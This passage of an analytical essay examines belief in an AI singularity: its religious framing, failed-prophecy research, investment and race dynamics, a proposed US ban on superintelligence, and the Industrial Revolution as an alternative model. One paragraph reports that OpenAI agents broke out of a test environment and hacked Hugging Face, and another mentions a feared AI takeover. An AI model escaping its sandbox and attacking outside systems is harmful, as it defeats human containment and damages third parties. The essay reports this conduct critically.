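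The idea of the singularity may have several sources. Its promise of eternal life could come from apocalyptic religion, its habit of ranking minds by intelligence from eugenics, and much of its vocabulary from science fiction. The feedback loop has a more ordinary origin. Good and Turing had worked with early computing machines and wondered what would happen if such machines could do their designers' job.

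### What believers get from the idea

The best evidence about function comes from the anthropologist Beth Singler, who studied two groups directly. In 2016 she attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university, where she joined discussions and observed the participants. The fifty to sixty attendees were mostly young white men studying philosophy or science. The organisers wanted to find a rule from which all other ethical decisions would follow, and one speaker urged the audience to use technology to phase out suffering. When Singler suggested to them that their search for an ultimate ground of goodness sounded rather like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

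Her second group was LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, where she mostly read without posting. She concentrated on a thought experiment from 2010 known as Roko's basilisk. A user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might encourage its own creation by torturing copies of people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. Learning of the argument would therefore put a reader in danger. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers psychological damage.

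Some forum members compared the basilisk to the God they had heard about at Sunday school, and others to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. Yet in a 2016 survey of the community, 84 percent of those who answered the question held no religious views.

According to Geraci and Robinson's summary, Singler argues that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear. The conference-goers were anxious about suffering and death, and the forum's users about a mind more powerful than their own. The belief also gave both groups something to do, such as spreading the message or giving money to research on AI safety.

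Fieldwork like this can find things that comparing texts would miss, including the organisers' denial. But one conference and one notorious thread are a small sample, and Singler chose both because they illustrated apocalyptic thinking. The basilisk is also a poor guide to what most people on the forum believed, since the forum's founder suppressed it. The study shows that ideas about superintelligence can work like a religion for some people. To show that people believe in an intelligence explosion because it comforts or frightens them, a researcher would have to compare them with people who have heard the same arguments but have no such emotional need.

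*Insights from Current Research on the Entanglements of AI and Religion* (Singler and Eiviler, 2025) reviews Singler's later work, including a study of people who say online that an algorithm has "blessed" them. She sorted these posts into seven types. Some were about how well users' own videos and posts had done, and others came from gig workers such as Lyft drivers. Singler and Eiviler acknowledge that such posts are fairly rare. They also compare the factions in AI with divisions within some faiths, where some members work on present problems while others prepare for a coming age. Farrell applies this point to politics. At the British government's AI summit in 2023, the main programme was taken up by AI's extinction risk and transformative promise, and the organisers left most other questions to a side event, the AI Fringe.

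Brennan has a good reply to the charge that all this is a secular religion. Torres describes a heaven that atheists intend to build for themselves because they miss the hope religion once gave them. Brennan answers that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that this isn't sinister. Trade unions and environmental campaigns also give their members purpose and friends. If that made their claims doubtful, we could trust hardly any organised group about its own cause.

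### From religious form to false forecast

Most of these scholars do not argue that the singularity's religious character makes it false. Geraci says the religious content of the popular books matters whether or not their predictions are accurate, because it influences what governments and companies fund. Singler and Eiviler recommend "methodological agnosticism", which means studying a belief without ruling on whether it is true.

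In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes a six-stage pattern: a corrupted world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, a rescue, and a utopia. Warnings about superintelligence fit all six stages, with AI researchers as the rescuers. Thelot concludes from this likeness that the warnings are "of less concern" for policy and more interesting as an expression of ancient anxieties.

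Thelot's own example of the rescue stage, a story in which scientists work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, is enough to refute this. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth. They would issue a warning, people would panic, engineers would try to deflect it, and everyone would hope for better times afterwards. These events would fit the pattern almost perfectly, and a government that ignored the astronomers for that reason would make a terrible mistake.

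Philosophers call this error the genetic fallacy: judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. For example, Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted a universe with a beginning because it sounded like Genesis. The 1965 discovery of radiation left over from the early universe convinced most of them. Farrell's essay mentions that Yudkowsky is self-taught and wrote a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction, and a reader similarly objected in the comments that neither fact has any bearing on whether Yudkowsky is right.

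Nuclear war is a closer parallel. Geraci and Robinson observe that people now use the word "apocalypse" for it as readily as for an act of God. Scientists who warned about the bomb described a world corrupted by an arms race, a catastrophe that might end civilisation, and a lasting peace if humanity changed in time. Their warnings had the form of a prophecy, but the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what the weapons could do. The parallel shows that an apocalyptic warning can describe a real danger, but not that AI is one. The direct evidence about nuclear weapons in 1950 was far stronger than the evidence for an intelligence explosion is now.

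The critics' best reply relies on that difference. When direct evidence is thin, people rely on expert judgement, so it matters how the experts formed their views. Suppose someone puts the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10 percent and then learns that most AI researchers expect one. If researchers are twice as likely to expect an explosion when one is coming than when one isn't, the estimate should rise to about 18 percent. If their culture would have led them to expect one either way, it should stay at 10 percent. Learning that the belief has religious roots can therefore cancel the increase, but it isn't a reason to go below 10 percent.

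As researchers measure more of the feedback loop directly, they depend less on anyone's judgement, and the origin of the belief matters less. That origin may still suggest which assumptions to check. Someone raised on stories of the end of the world might too readily assume that the change will be sudden and unstoppable and will affect everyone at once. One such check, Ord's work on generation times, makes a literal infinity look very unlikely but leaves several years of explosive growth possible.

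Scholars of religion who criticize the idea of the singularity need the same technical evidence as everyone else. Crockford's article includes the argument that AI systems can solve only the specific problem they were built for, and that talking has proved hard for machines to reproduce. Language models have since made both points out of date. This doesn't weaken her comparison with millenarian movements, but anyone who had relied on that comparison to predict what AI would be able to do in 2026 would have been badly wrong.

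Apocalyptic predictions also have a poor record, which is a better reason for doubt than their form. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world. The list is a reason to doubt any confident date, but it could never have included a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. Most of the predictions also relied on scripture or revelation, so their failure is weak evidence about a forecast based on the speed of AI research.

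### When the date passes

Critics often say that believers never learn from failed predictions. Their usual source is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The psychologists and their assistants secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and thought flying saucers would rescue her followers first. According to the book, the group avoided publicity until the saucers failed to come, then announced that its goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood and began eagerly seeking converts. The case became a famous illustration of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts.

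In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Martin believed that aliens had ordered her to spread the news, and her follower Charles Laughead had sent announcements to editors and publishers. After the flood failed to come, the group broke up. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected a physical rescue, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

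The researchers had also interfered. Martin's followers regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he told them that he was losing his faith, then returned to say that all his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message that explained why the flood had not come. So Riecken helped cause the reaction that a book he co-wrote used as its main evidence of how people naturally respond to disappointment.

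Later studies mostly failed to find the effect that Festinger and his colleagues described. Kelly cites research on a Pentecostal group that did not start seeking converts after the apocalypse it predicted did not happen, and on a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm. Failed predictions also reduced recruitment among Jehovah's Witnesses. Kelly argues that earlier reviews exaggerated how many groups survive a failed prophecy, because groups that have vanished are harder to study.

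The blog post *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes Ryan Whalen of the news site The Debrief, who accepts that Kelly has exposed many ethical breaches but reports that not everyone thinks the older work has been discredited. Martin and the Laugheads gave up the flood prediction but kept their belief in aliens and psychic messages. A failed date seems usually to destroy belief in that date and often breaks up the group, but the broader worldview can survive.

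Believers in the singularity had learned from Festinger's original account too. The LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* points out that one of Yudkowsky's essays on group behavior relies on Festinger's book.

Believers differ in how they respond when they are wrong. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 computers would match the processing power of the brain and there would be no clear distinction between humans and machines. The second part was clearly wrong, yet in 2017 he still dated the singularity to 2045, as he had in his 2005 book. Lifland and colleagues publish regular updates to their timelines, and Davidson changed his estimates of individual links in the loop when METR's assessment came out. That looks much more like ordinary forecasting than like prophecy. But METR's results were encouraging for anyone who expected fast progress, and it is easier to revise a forecast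 towards what one already believes. How these forecasters responded to two years of disappointing results would be a better test.

Giving up a date while keeping the theory is not in itself a sign of faith. An engineer whose fusion reactor is ten years late may still be right about the physics. Much depends on how people explain the failure. Many people feared that computers would break down on 1 January 2000, because older software stored only the last two digits of the year, but very little went wrong. Programmers could say that their work had prevented the disaster. Martin's group made the same claim about the flood, but the programmers could point to the code they had repaired.

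Vinge wrote in a 1993 essay that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030. If it has not arrived by then, anyone who still relies on the essay will have to explain what he got wrong, or set a new date and say what would count against it.

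## How belief in a singularity affects investment and law

Companies, investors and legislators are already acting on the expectation of an intelligence explosion, so the idea can change the course of AI even if no explosion comes. Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how forecasts change the behaviour of the people who hear them. Harro van Lente, who did much of the early work in this field, described in 1993 how a technological promise turns into an obligation. The process runs roughly like this:

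1. Engineers promise that a technology will do something valuable.
2. Investors or governments provide money, and researchers move into the field.
3. The engineers now have to deliver. Their backers set targets, and rivals start programmes of their own for fear of missing out.
4. All this activity makes the promise look more credible to the next investor.

Sometimes people make a forecast come true by sincerely believing it and acting on it. If enough depositors expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, it fails. Belief is not enough for a new technology, which also has to be physically possible, and somebody has to work out how to build it. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. The United States and Britain, afraid of falling behind, started large programmes in response. The promise of reasoning machines attracted money and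 staff, but it did not produce the machines.

### Moore's law as a timetable

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted ten more years of doubling, which would take the number from about 60 to about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and the industry roughly kept to that pace for four decades.

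Moore's law held partly because chip makers and their suppliers planned around it. A smaller transistor requires new printing machines, materials and design software, which come from different companies and take years to develop. A supplier that finished two years early would have no customers, and a chip maker that finished two years late would lose its customers to a rival. Moore's law let them all aim for the same date. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set out how small transistors had to be in each future year and marked the problems that had no known solution.

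Companies kept spending more on chip research because they had a schedule to keep, which helps to explain the eighteenfold fall in its productivity that Thorstad cites.

Belief in a schedule could not overcome every obstacle, though. Intel put money and confidence behind its forecasts about both components and clock speed, but only the one about components came true. The company expected the clock speed of its chips to keep rising and talked of reaching 10 gigahertz. In 2004 it cancelled a 4-gigahertz chip, largely because faster chips ran too hot.

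Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge, Kurzweil and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, all used Moore's law as a template for technology in general. Altman called a 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". But if Moore's law held partly because the chip industry worked to maintain it, it is weak evidence that other technologies will improve exponentially on their own.

In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. One company's targets coordinate efforts much less than a roadmap shared by a whole industry, but staff, investors and rivals can still use them to plan.

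### How the promise paid for OpenAI

OpenAI's history follows van Lente's steps fairly closely. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, Farrell (2025) reviews *More Everything Forever*, science writer Adam Becker's book about the ideas behind Silicon Valley's plans for AI. Farrell recounts that OpenAI's founders believed the singularity was near and persuaded rich people that they had to do something about it. The founders set up a non-profit because they did not trust commercial interests to get AI right.

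The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Hao suggests that Altman copied Musk's way of talking about the danger to win him over. If so, the expectation that AI would be dangerous raised money whether or not Altman shared it.

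The promise then became expensive to keep, because OpenAI's researchers found that language models improved as they got larger, and training larger ones took more money than donors would give. In 2019 the company created a profit-making arm, and Microsoft began investing. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, puts Microsoft's total at $13 billion. When the non-profit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed, and employees threatened to leave. He returned within days. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit."

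That goes too far. The episode shows that by 2023 OpenAI's biggest backer and its staff could defeat the board. It reveals little about why people founded the company eight years earlier, because a promise creates obligations to investors whether it is sincere or cynical.

O'Sullivan also describes a wider loop in which investors put in money because human-level AI seems near, researchers join the companies where the future seems to be happening, and other approaches to AI lose both money and researchers. He observes that forecasters have put human-level AI a couple of decades away since the middle of the last century, which he says is close enough to justify investment but too distant for anyone to be held to account. That is a fair description of the past, but it does not fit Lifland and colleagues, who expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's whole research staff, a date soon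 enough for them to be held to account.

Becker thinks the vision behind all this spending, a future in space with unlimited energy and time, is badly wrong. Farrell is less sure that the vision was useless, and compares it with Max Weber's theory that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove the work and saving behind early capitalism. He suggests that hope for the singularity may similarly have led people to fund AI models that would otherwise have looked too expensive, but adds, "Perhaps not." Researchers at Google, which had an enormous income from advertising, invented the transformer, the design that ChatGPT uses, so something like today's language models would probably have been developed without belief in the singularity. That belief more plausibly explains why a small company spent so much on making the models larger before it had a product to sell.

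### Why belief in inevitability starts a race

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society transformationalists. Strong transformationalists think a transformation is certain, and weak ones think it is likely. Sceptics differ in a similar way. Some, like Modis, merely fit a different curve, while others doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

The two sides' forecasts depend on whether they expect innovations or the bottlenecks that hold them up to grow faster. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is something like a singularity. If bottlenecks grow faster, progress stagnates, and if the two keep pace, growth stays steady. Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge of today's AI cannot settle the question, because each answer depends on a view of how history works.

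They also show how such a view can come to look like expert knowledge. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of AI experts instead. But in one of those surveys, only 31 percent of the people asked had answered, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators ran. Some of the experts had probably got their expectations from Vinge and Kurzweil.

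Their argument works well against Kurzweil's forecast, which covers the whole universe, but less well against Davidson's, which depends on a feedback loop that researchers can now partly measure.

Fisher and Severini's most important point is that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Vinge argued in 1993 that the advantages of superhuman machines were so great that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini call this a "competition explosion", adding it to Chalmers's explosions of speed and intelligence.

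This also helps explain why people at AI companies build something they think could destroy the world, a question raised in Thompson (2026), *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent if it builds a superintelligence first and 20 percent if a more careless rival does. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the company can halve the risk by winning. If the rival has only a one in four chance of going ahead, holding back cuts the risk to 5 percent. The company should hold back whenever that chance is below one half. Believing that AI is inevitable therefore removes the main reason to stop, even for someone very worried about the danger.

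Each company that joins the race gives the others a reason to think AI is inevitable. The calculation is also easy to abuse, because every company can assume it is the careful one.

Governments reason similarly. Farrell reports, from off-the-record conversations, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something loosely like Vinge's singularity soon, and that this was the main reason the United States denied China the most advanced AI chips. They thought that if American AI could stay ahead for a couple of years, it would reach take-off and give the country a lasting advantage. Readers cannot check these conversations, and the administration's public case for the controls also emphasised China's military. But President Trump openly linked superintelligence to national advantage in September 2026, when he told an audience at the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence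 wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The race to build a superintelligence can do harm even if it never produces one. During a test in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do. That is plausible, but companies also take careless risks in ordinary commercial competition, so the incident alone can't show that belief in superintelligence was to blame.

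### What companies and legislators are doing now

OpenAI seems to treat automated AI research as its most important goal. The economics blogger Noah Smith, introducing Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), quotes a post on X about a podcast interview with the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. According to the post, Brown said that this is OpenAI's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. The evidence is second-hand, but it is consistent with the timetable Altman announced. If Brown is right, OpenAI is giving up some income now because it expects automated research to be worth more.

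Recursive self-improvement also matters to investors in Anthropic. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) calls the intelligence explosion one of the promises of the AI boom, and discusses METR's assessment alongside Anthropic's plan to sell shares that month at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The timing gave Anthropic an obvious interest in a striking result, but its redactions are a better reason for doubt because they prevent outsiders from checking the result.

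In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of AI in San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI, and notes that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears that AI was getting out of control, and Thompson reports that dozens of politicians around the world called for new safety rules.

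Senator Bernie Sanders had already announced a bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, and by early December it had not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists its main measures:

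- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules
- up to 20 years in prison for people who break the ban, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies
- a national policy of seeking international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere

The last measure addresses the problem of the careless rival. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

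The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than Chalmers's. It covers any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president said the model might count as artificial general intelligence. Under the bill, a company that promises investors human-level AI may therefore be giving prosecutors evidence that it is about to break the law.

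The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the ability to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can already automate such research. If so, the bill would outlaw existing products, although Casar had said it would not pause all AI systems. This is a serious drafting problem. METR measured a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, and the bill does not make clear whether that counts as "greatly".

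A day after METR published its assessment in November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He later called a "skinny bill" against it a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. A narrower law could avoid defining intelligence, but it would still have to specify how much AI help in research counts as recursive self-improvement.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, and expects people to remain necessary for the parts of a job that nobody can specify as a task. Those people also give a company many chances to notice when something has gone wrong. A fully closed loop, in which AI research proceeds without people, would remove those chances, so he considers it a more important and more practical target for regulation than superintelligence. This proposal doesn't depend on a forecast,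 because a legislator can want people to oversee AI research whether or not removing them would lead to an intelligence explosion.

### When believers pay for the loop

If belief in a singularity raises hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and makes automated research a company's first priority, then some critics are wrong to treat a social explanation of that belief as a reason to ignore the engineering forecast. A better explanation of the enthusiasm gives more reason to expect a serious attempt to build a loop in which AI improves itself.

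The growth equation shows how much such an attempt could achieve. In the earlier case where r is 0.8, ideas get harder to find too quickly for an explosion, and a thousandfold rise in AI's efficiency takes 20 years with a fixed stock of chips. If investors pay to triple the stock every year, the same rise takes about 3.3 years, and the company ends up with 39 times as many chips. Efficiency still never reaches infinity, and if investors stop adding chips, each doubling again takes longer than the one before.

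Money can therefore make a weak loop look explosive for several years, but it can't make the loop strong. Naam estimates that the present loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith summarises, likewise find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of progress has cost more. If they are right, the current pace depends heavily on investors continuing to believe.

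Engineering forecasters who expect computing power to keep growing threefold a year are also predicting what investors will think in 2028, because that growth depends on investment. Belief in a forecast can also keep it from coming true. If Congress bans self-improving AI because its members expect an intelligence explosion, the ban may prevent one.

### Does it matter whether there is an explosion?

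Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every AI safety discussion he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He has come to doubt that this is the right discussion. He wrote in September that AI is already superhuman in many respects and improving very fast, so "the AI of 2040 is going to look godlike" with or without a singularity in 2027.

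The danger of a system depends on what it can do and who controls it, not on how its developers built it. An AI that can design a pathogen is no safer because engineers took fifteen years to build it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also did so without an intelligence explosion. Smith's argument is also useful in politics, because people who disagree about r can still agree to protect laboratories and computer networks.

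The speed of AI progress determines how much time people have to respond. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that were not in the first draft. If AI had been improving ten times as fast, those 40 months would have brought as much progress as about 33 years at the actual pace. Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani favour making society more resilient, which also takes time.

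Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, expects very rapid progress soon, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, Smith's date of 2040 is far too late to plan for. If progress is fast but not that fast, governments have time to test rules and correct their mistakes.

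Sanders and Casar's bill would stop advanced AI development first and let the new department write its rules afterwards. This order makes sense mainly on Christiano's view. It would be prudent if the rules would otherwise come too late, but if there is time to write them while development continues, the pause would delay useful AI for little gain.

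## The Industrial Revolution as the alternative model

Richard Arkwright opened a water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Parliament did not provide paid inspectors to enforce limits on children's working hours in such mills until 1833. People who doubt the singularity often point to histories like this one, in which machines spread over decades and governments took even longer to respond. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi accept that a singularity can happen, but they think it already happened, in the Industrial Revolution.

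### Shalizi's checklist

Shalizi made the claim twelve years before ChatGPT appeared, in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post that he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion". The singularity, he wrote, has already happened. People call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and it was over by the end of 1918. He listed six features that a singularity ought to have and found all of them in that period:

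- Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate it far.
- Human life changed massively and bewilderingly, including the environment, ways of thinking and social organisation.
- The old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced a fusion with machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control arose, namely markets and modern bureaucracies.
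- Those systems kept expanding and drew in more and more of the world.

Most of the list fits the Industrial Revolution well. Thomas Malthus, one of the cleverest economists of his time, argued in 1798 that a growing population would keep pushing wages back towards subsistence. But over the next century Britain's population more than tripled while real wages more than doubled. In 1865 news took over a week to cross the Atlantic by ship, and from 1866 a telegraph cable carried it in minutes. Fusion with machines fits least well, because mill workers had to keep pace with spinning machines but did not merge with them in Kurzweil's sense.

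Shalizi's list describes accelerating change and a limit to prediction, two of the meanings "singularity" has had since von Neumann and Vinge, but it does not describe an intelligence explosion. The Industrial Revolution had feedback loops, since steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied coal for more steam engines, but people still did the inventing. Shalizi could therefore be right about the nineteenth century without Good being wrong about machines that design better machines.

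Later writers have not kept Shalizi's end date of 1918. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees with Shalizi and dates the rupture to the years from 1776 to 1914. Before 1800, he argues, an economy worked much the same way at the end of a century as at its beginning. But he also describes a second stage, from 1870 to 2010, that set the patterns for the future, and notes that only 10 percent of people in 2013 lived in countries with incomes above $20,000 a head. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, drops the 1918 date and describes a "Slow Singularity" that is still going on and includes mechanised factories, electricity, computers and AI as stages.

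When the singularity ended, if it did, affects how useful it is as a precedent. If it ended in 1918, AI might be the start of another one, with its own causes and pace. If it never ended, AI is a later stage of the same process, and there is more reason to expect the old patterns to continue. Farrell and Shalizi now take the second view, though they have not shown that it is right.

### Prices, categories and language models

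Farrell and Shalizi published a fuller version of the model in May 2026. It builds on the work of Herbert Simon, a founder of AI who also studied how organisations make decisions. Simon thought that no individual can take in more than a fraction of the information needed to run a complex society, so people rely on institutions to process it for them.

These institutions work by simplifying. A price lets a baker buy flour without knowing anything about the harvest, a government department sorts millions of people into a few categories, and an election turns the opinions of a whole country into one result. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, call such summaries useful but lossy, meaning that they leave out information that nobody can recover from the summary. That information can be very important. Before the 2008 financial crisis,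 central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the trouble was building.

Simplifying also moves money from one group to another. In the 1850s Chicago's grain merchants began sorting wheat into standard grades, so that a buyer could order a grade without inspecting the sacks. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 3 percent dirt. An elevator company, which stored grain and sold it on, could buy wheat with 1 percent dirt at the top price and wheat with 5 percent at a lower one. It could then mix the two in equal parts and sell the whole lot as top grade, because the mixture contained 3 percent dirt. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. Illinois took over grain inspection in 1871, and in 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the state's power to regulate the elevators.

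Industrial machines needed institutions of this kind. Britain's early railways belonged to many separate companies, so a passenger might cross several companies' tracks on one journey. In 1842 some of the companies set up the Railway Clearing House, which worked out how much of each fare every company was owed. It came to employ more than a thousand clerks. Without it, or something like it, the railways would hardly have worked as a network.

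Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans argue in the 2025 paper that large AI models are a new member of this family. A language model compresses an enormous body of writing into statistical patterns that people can use in new ways. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants. In *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi had called language models "recent and still-minor members" of a family that includes the market system.

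This comparison raises different questions from those singularity writers ask. One is whether AI will make culture more uniform, as Max Weber feared bureaucracy and markets would, or expose people to more ways of living, as John Stuart Mill hoped trade would. Another is how writers and AI companies will divide the income from written work. Farrell and colleagues expect a conflict because the two groups need each other, but each earns more when the other's share is smaller.

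Farrell and Shalizi also blame singularity thinking for bad policy. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell (2026) says it helped inspire Elon Musk's project to cut back the US government. Firing officials would do little harm if their only job were to carry out the leader's orders and AI could soon do that better. But officials also have to weigh goals that no formula can compare, such as getting relief to unemployed people quickly and choosing public works that will help the economy for years. A more capable AI would not settle how much each goal should count, because that is a political choice. This argument is sound and would hold even for a superintelligence, but it applies less to the many routine government tasks where the goal is clear.

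### Growth, wages and laws in Britain

In the 1980s, Nicholas Crafts's estimates of slow growth replaced historians' earlier belief that the British economy took off suddenly in the 1780s. By his figures, output per person grew by about 0.2 percent a year between 1760 and 1800 and by about 0.5 percent a year between 1800 and 1830, so the average person produced only about a quarter more after seventy years. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports that growth rose above 1 percent a year only after 1830, which is also when Crafts found the main gains from steam.

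Workers waited even longer for their share. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. If wages had kept up, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30 percent more than they did. Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Over the following sixty years output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent, so wages had nearly caught up by 1900, but by then most of the people who had worked through the pause had died. Some economic historians dispute the size of the pause, and Gregory Clark's wage figures show larger gains before 1840.

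Averages also hide what happened to particular groups. When machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, demand boomed for hand-loom weavers to turn it into cloth, and in 1806 a cotton weaver could earn around 20 shillings a week. By 1830 weavers earned about 6, because too many of them were competing for work and power looms were spreading. Kishtainy describes weavers in mid-century Manchester who survived by working 18-hour days. Weavers had prospered when machines took over spinning, but were ruined once machines took over weaving too. Programmers whose pay rises because AI has sped up part of their job may likewise see it fall if AI automates the rest.

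Laws came later still. The table counts the years from Arkwright's first mill.

| British institution | Year | Years after 1771 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid factory inspectors | 1833 | 62 |
| Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills | 1847 | 76 |
| Secure legal status for trade unions | 1871 | 100 |
| Compulsory elementary schooling in England and Wales | 1880 | 109 |
| State old-age pensions | 1908 | 137 |
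| Votes for all men over 21 and most women over 30 | 1918 | 147 |

Counting from 1771 makes the delays look longer than they were, since few people worked in mills at first and industry was not the only reason for these reforms. But even after Parliament passed a law to protect mill apprentices in 1802, it took another 31 years to provide paid inspectors to enforce it. The United States was no faster with its financial markets. Brokers founded what became the New York Stock Exchange in 1792, and Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1934. Farrell and colleagues stress that people inside and outside the industries had to fight for such institutions.

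The dates fit that claim better for laws than for wages. Wages began to catch up around 1840, about three decades before unions were legally secure and well before most working men could vote. In Allen's mainly economic explanation, new machinery first raised the demand for capital, so profits rose, and wages followed once owners had saved and invested enough to equip more of the workforce. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo put more weight on new kinds of work, such as engineering and operating telephones, which became more important after 1850. Political struggle won shorter hours, schools and pensions, but it probably did not end the pause in wage growth.

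### What the model predicts for AI

Farrell and Shalizi do not claim to forecast AI's future. Farrell expects a mess that is partly like today's and partly different, which is too vague a prediction to be easily proved wrong. The history behind their model supports more definite predictions, each of which could prove false.

If the Industrial Revolution is the right model, AI should help some people and places long before others, and it should make most of its mistakes in unusual cases. The reason for the second prediction, according to Farrell and colleagues, is that a statistical model does best on situations common in its training data. A regulator could test this by comparing a system's error rates for common and rare types of benefit claim. If newer systems handled rare claims as well as common ones, the second prediction would be wrong.

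If AI follows the Industrial Revolution, we should also expect people to fight over the gains. We can track this by comparing output per worker with typical pay in the jobs that use AI most. If pay rose as fast as output from the start, Engels' pause would be a poor guide. A gap would be only weak evidence for the model, because pay in many rich countries was already lagging behind productivity before current AI systems arrived, and a singularity in which machines replaced most workers would also produce a gap.

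If AI follows the pattern of the Industrial Revolution, new institutions should appear slowly. The European Union's AI Act came into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release, which contradicts this prediction if taken literally. But Britain's law of 1802 also came early and achieved little, so a fairer test is how long governments take to enforce their rules effectively. The nineteenth-century delays also need not recur, because countries now have regulators, statistics offices and a vote for every adult, all of which Britain had to establish while industrialising.

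Lastly, if this model is right, nobody should be able to name the date when everything changed. Britain's output per person took about seventy years to rise by a quarter. If US output grows by 9 or 10 percent a year, as in the Anthropic projection that Clark cited in Bangkok, it will rise by a quarter in about two and a half years. Several years of growth that fast would be very hard to reconcile with a slow singularity. The predictions about conflict could still hold, since faster change would give people less time to settle who gains. The model would fail more completely if AI improved so fast inside one company that its effects arrived before courts, competitors or voters could respond.

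### Does the model explain anything?

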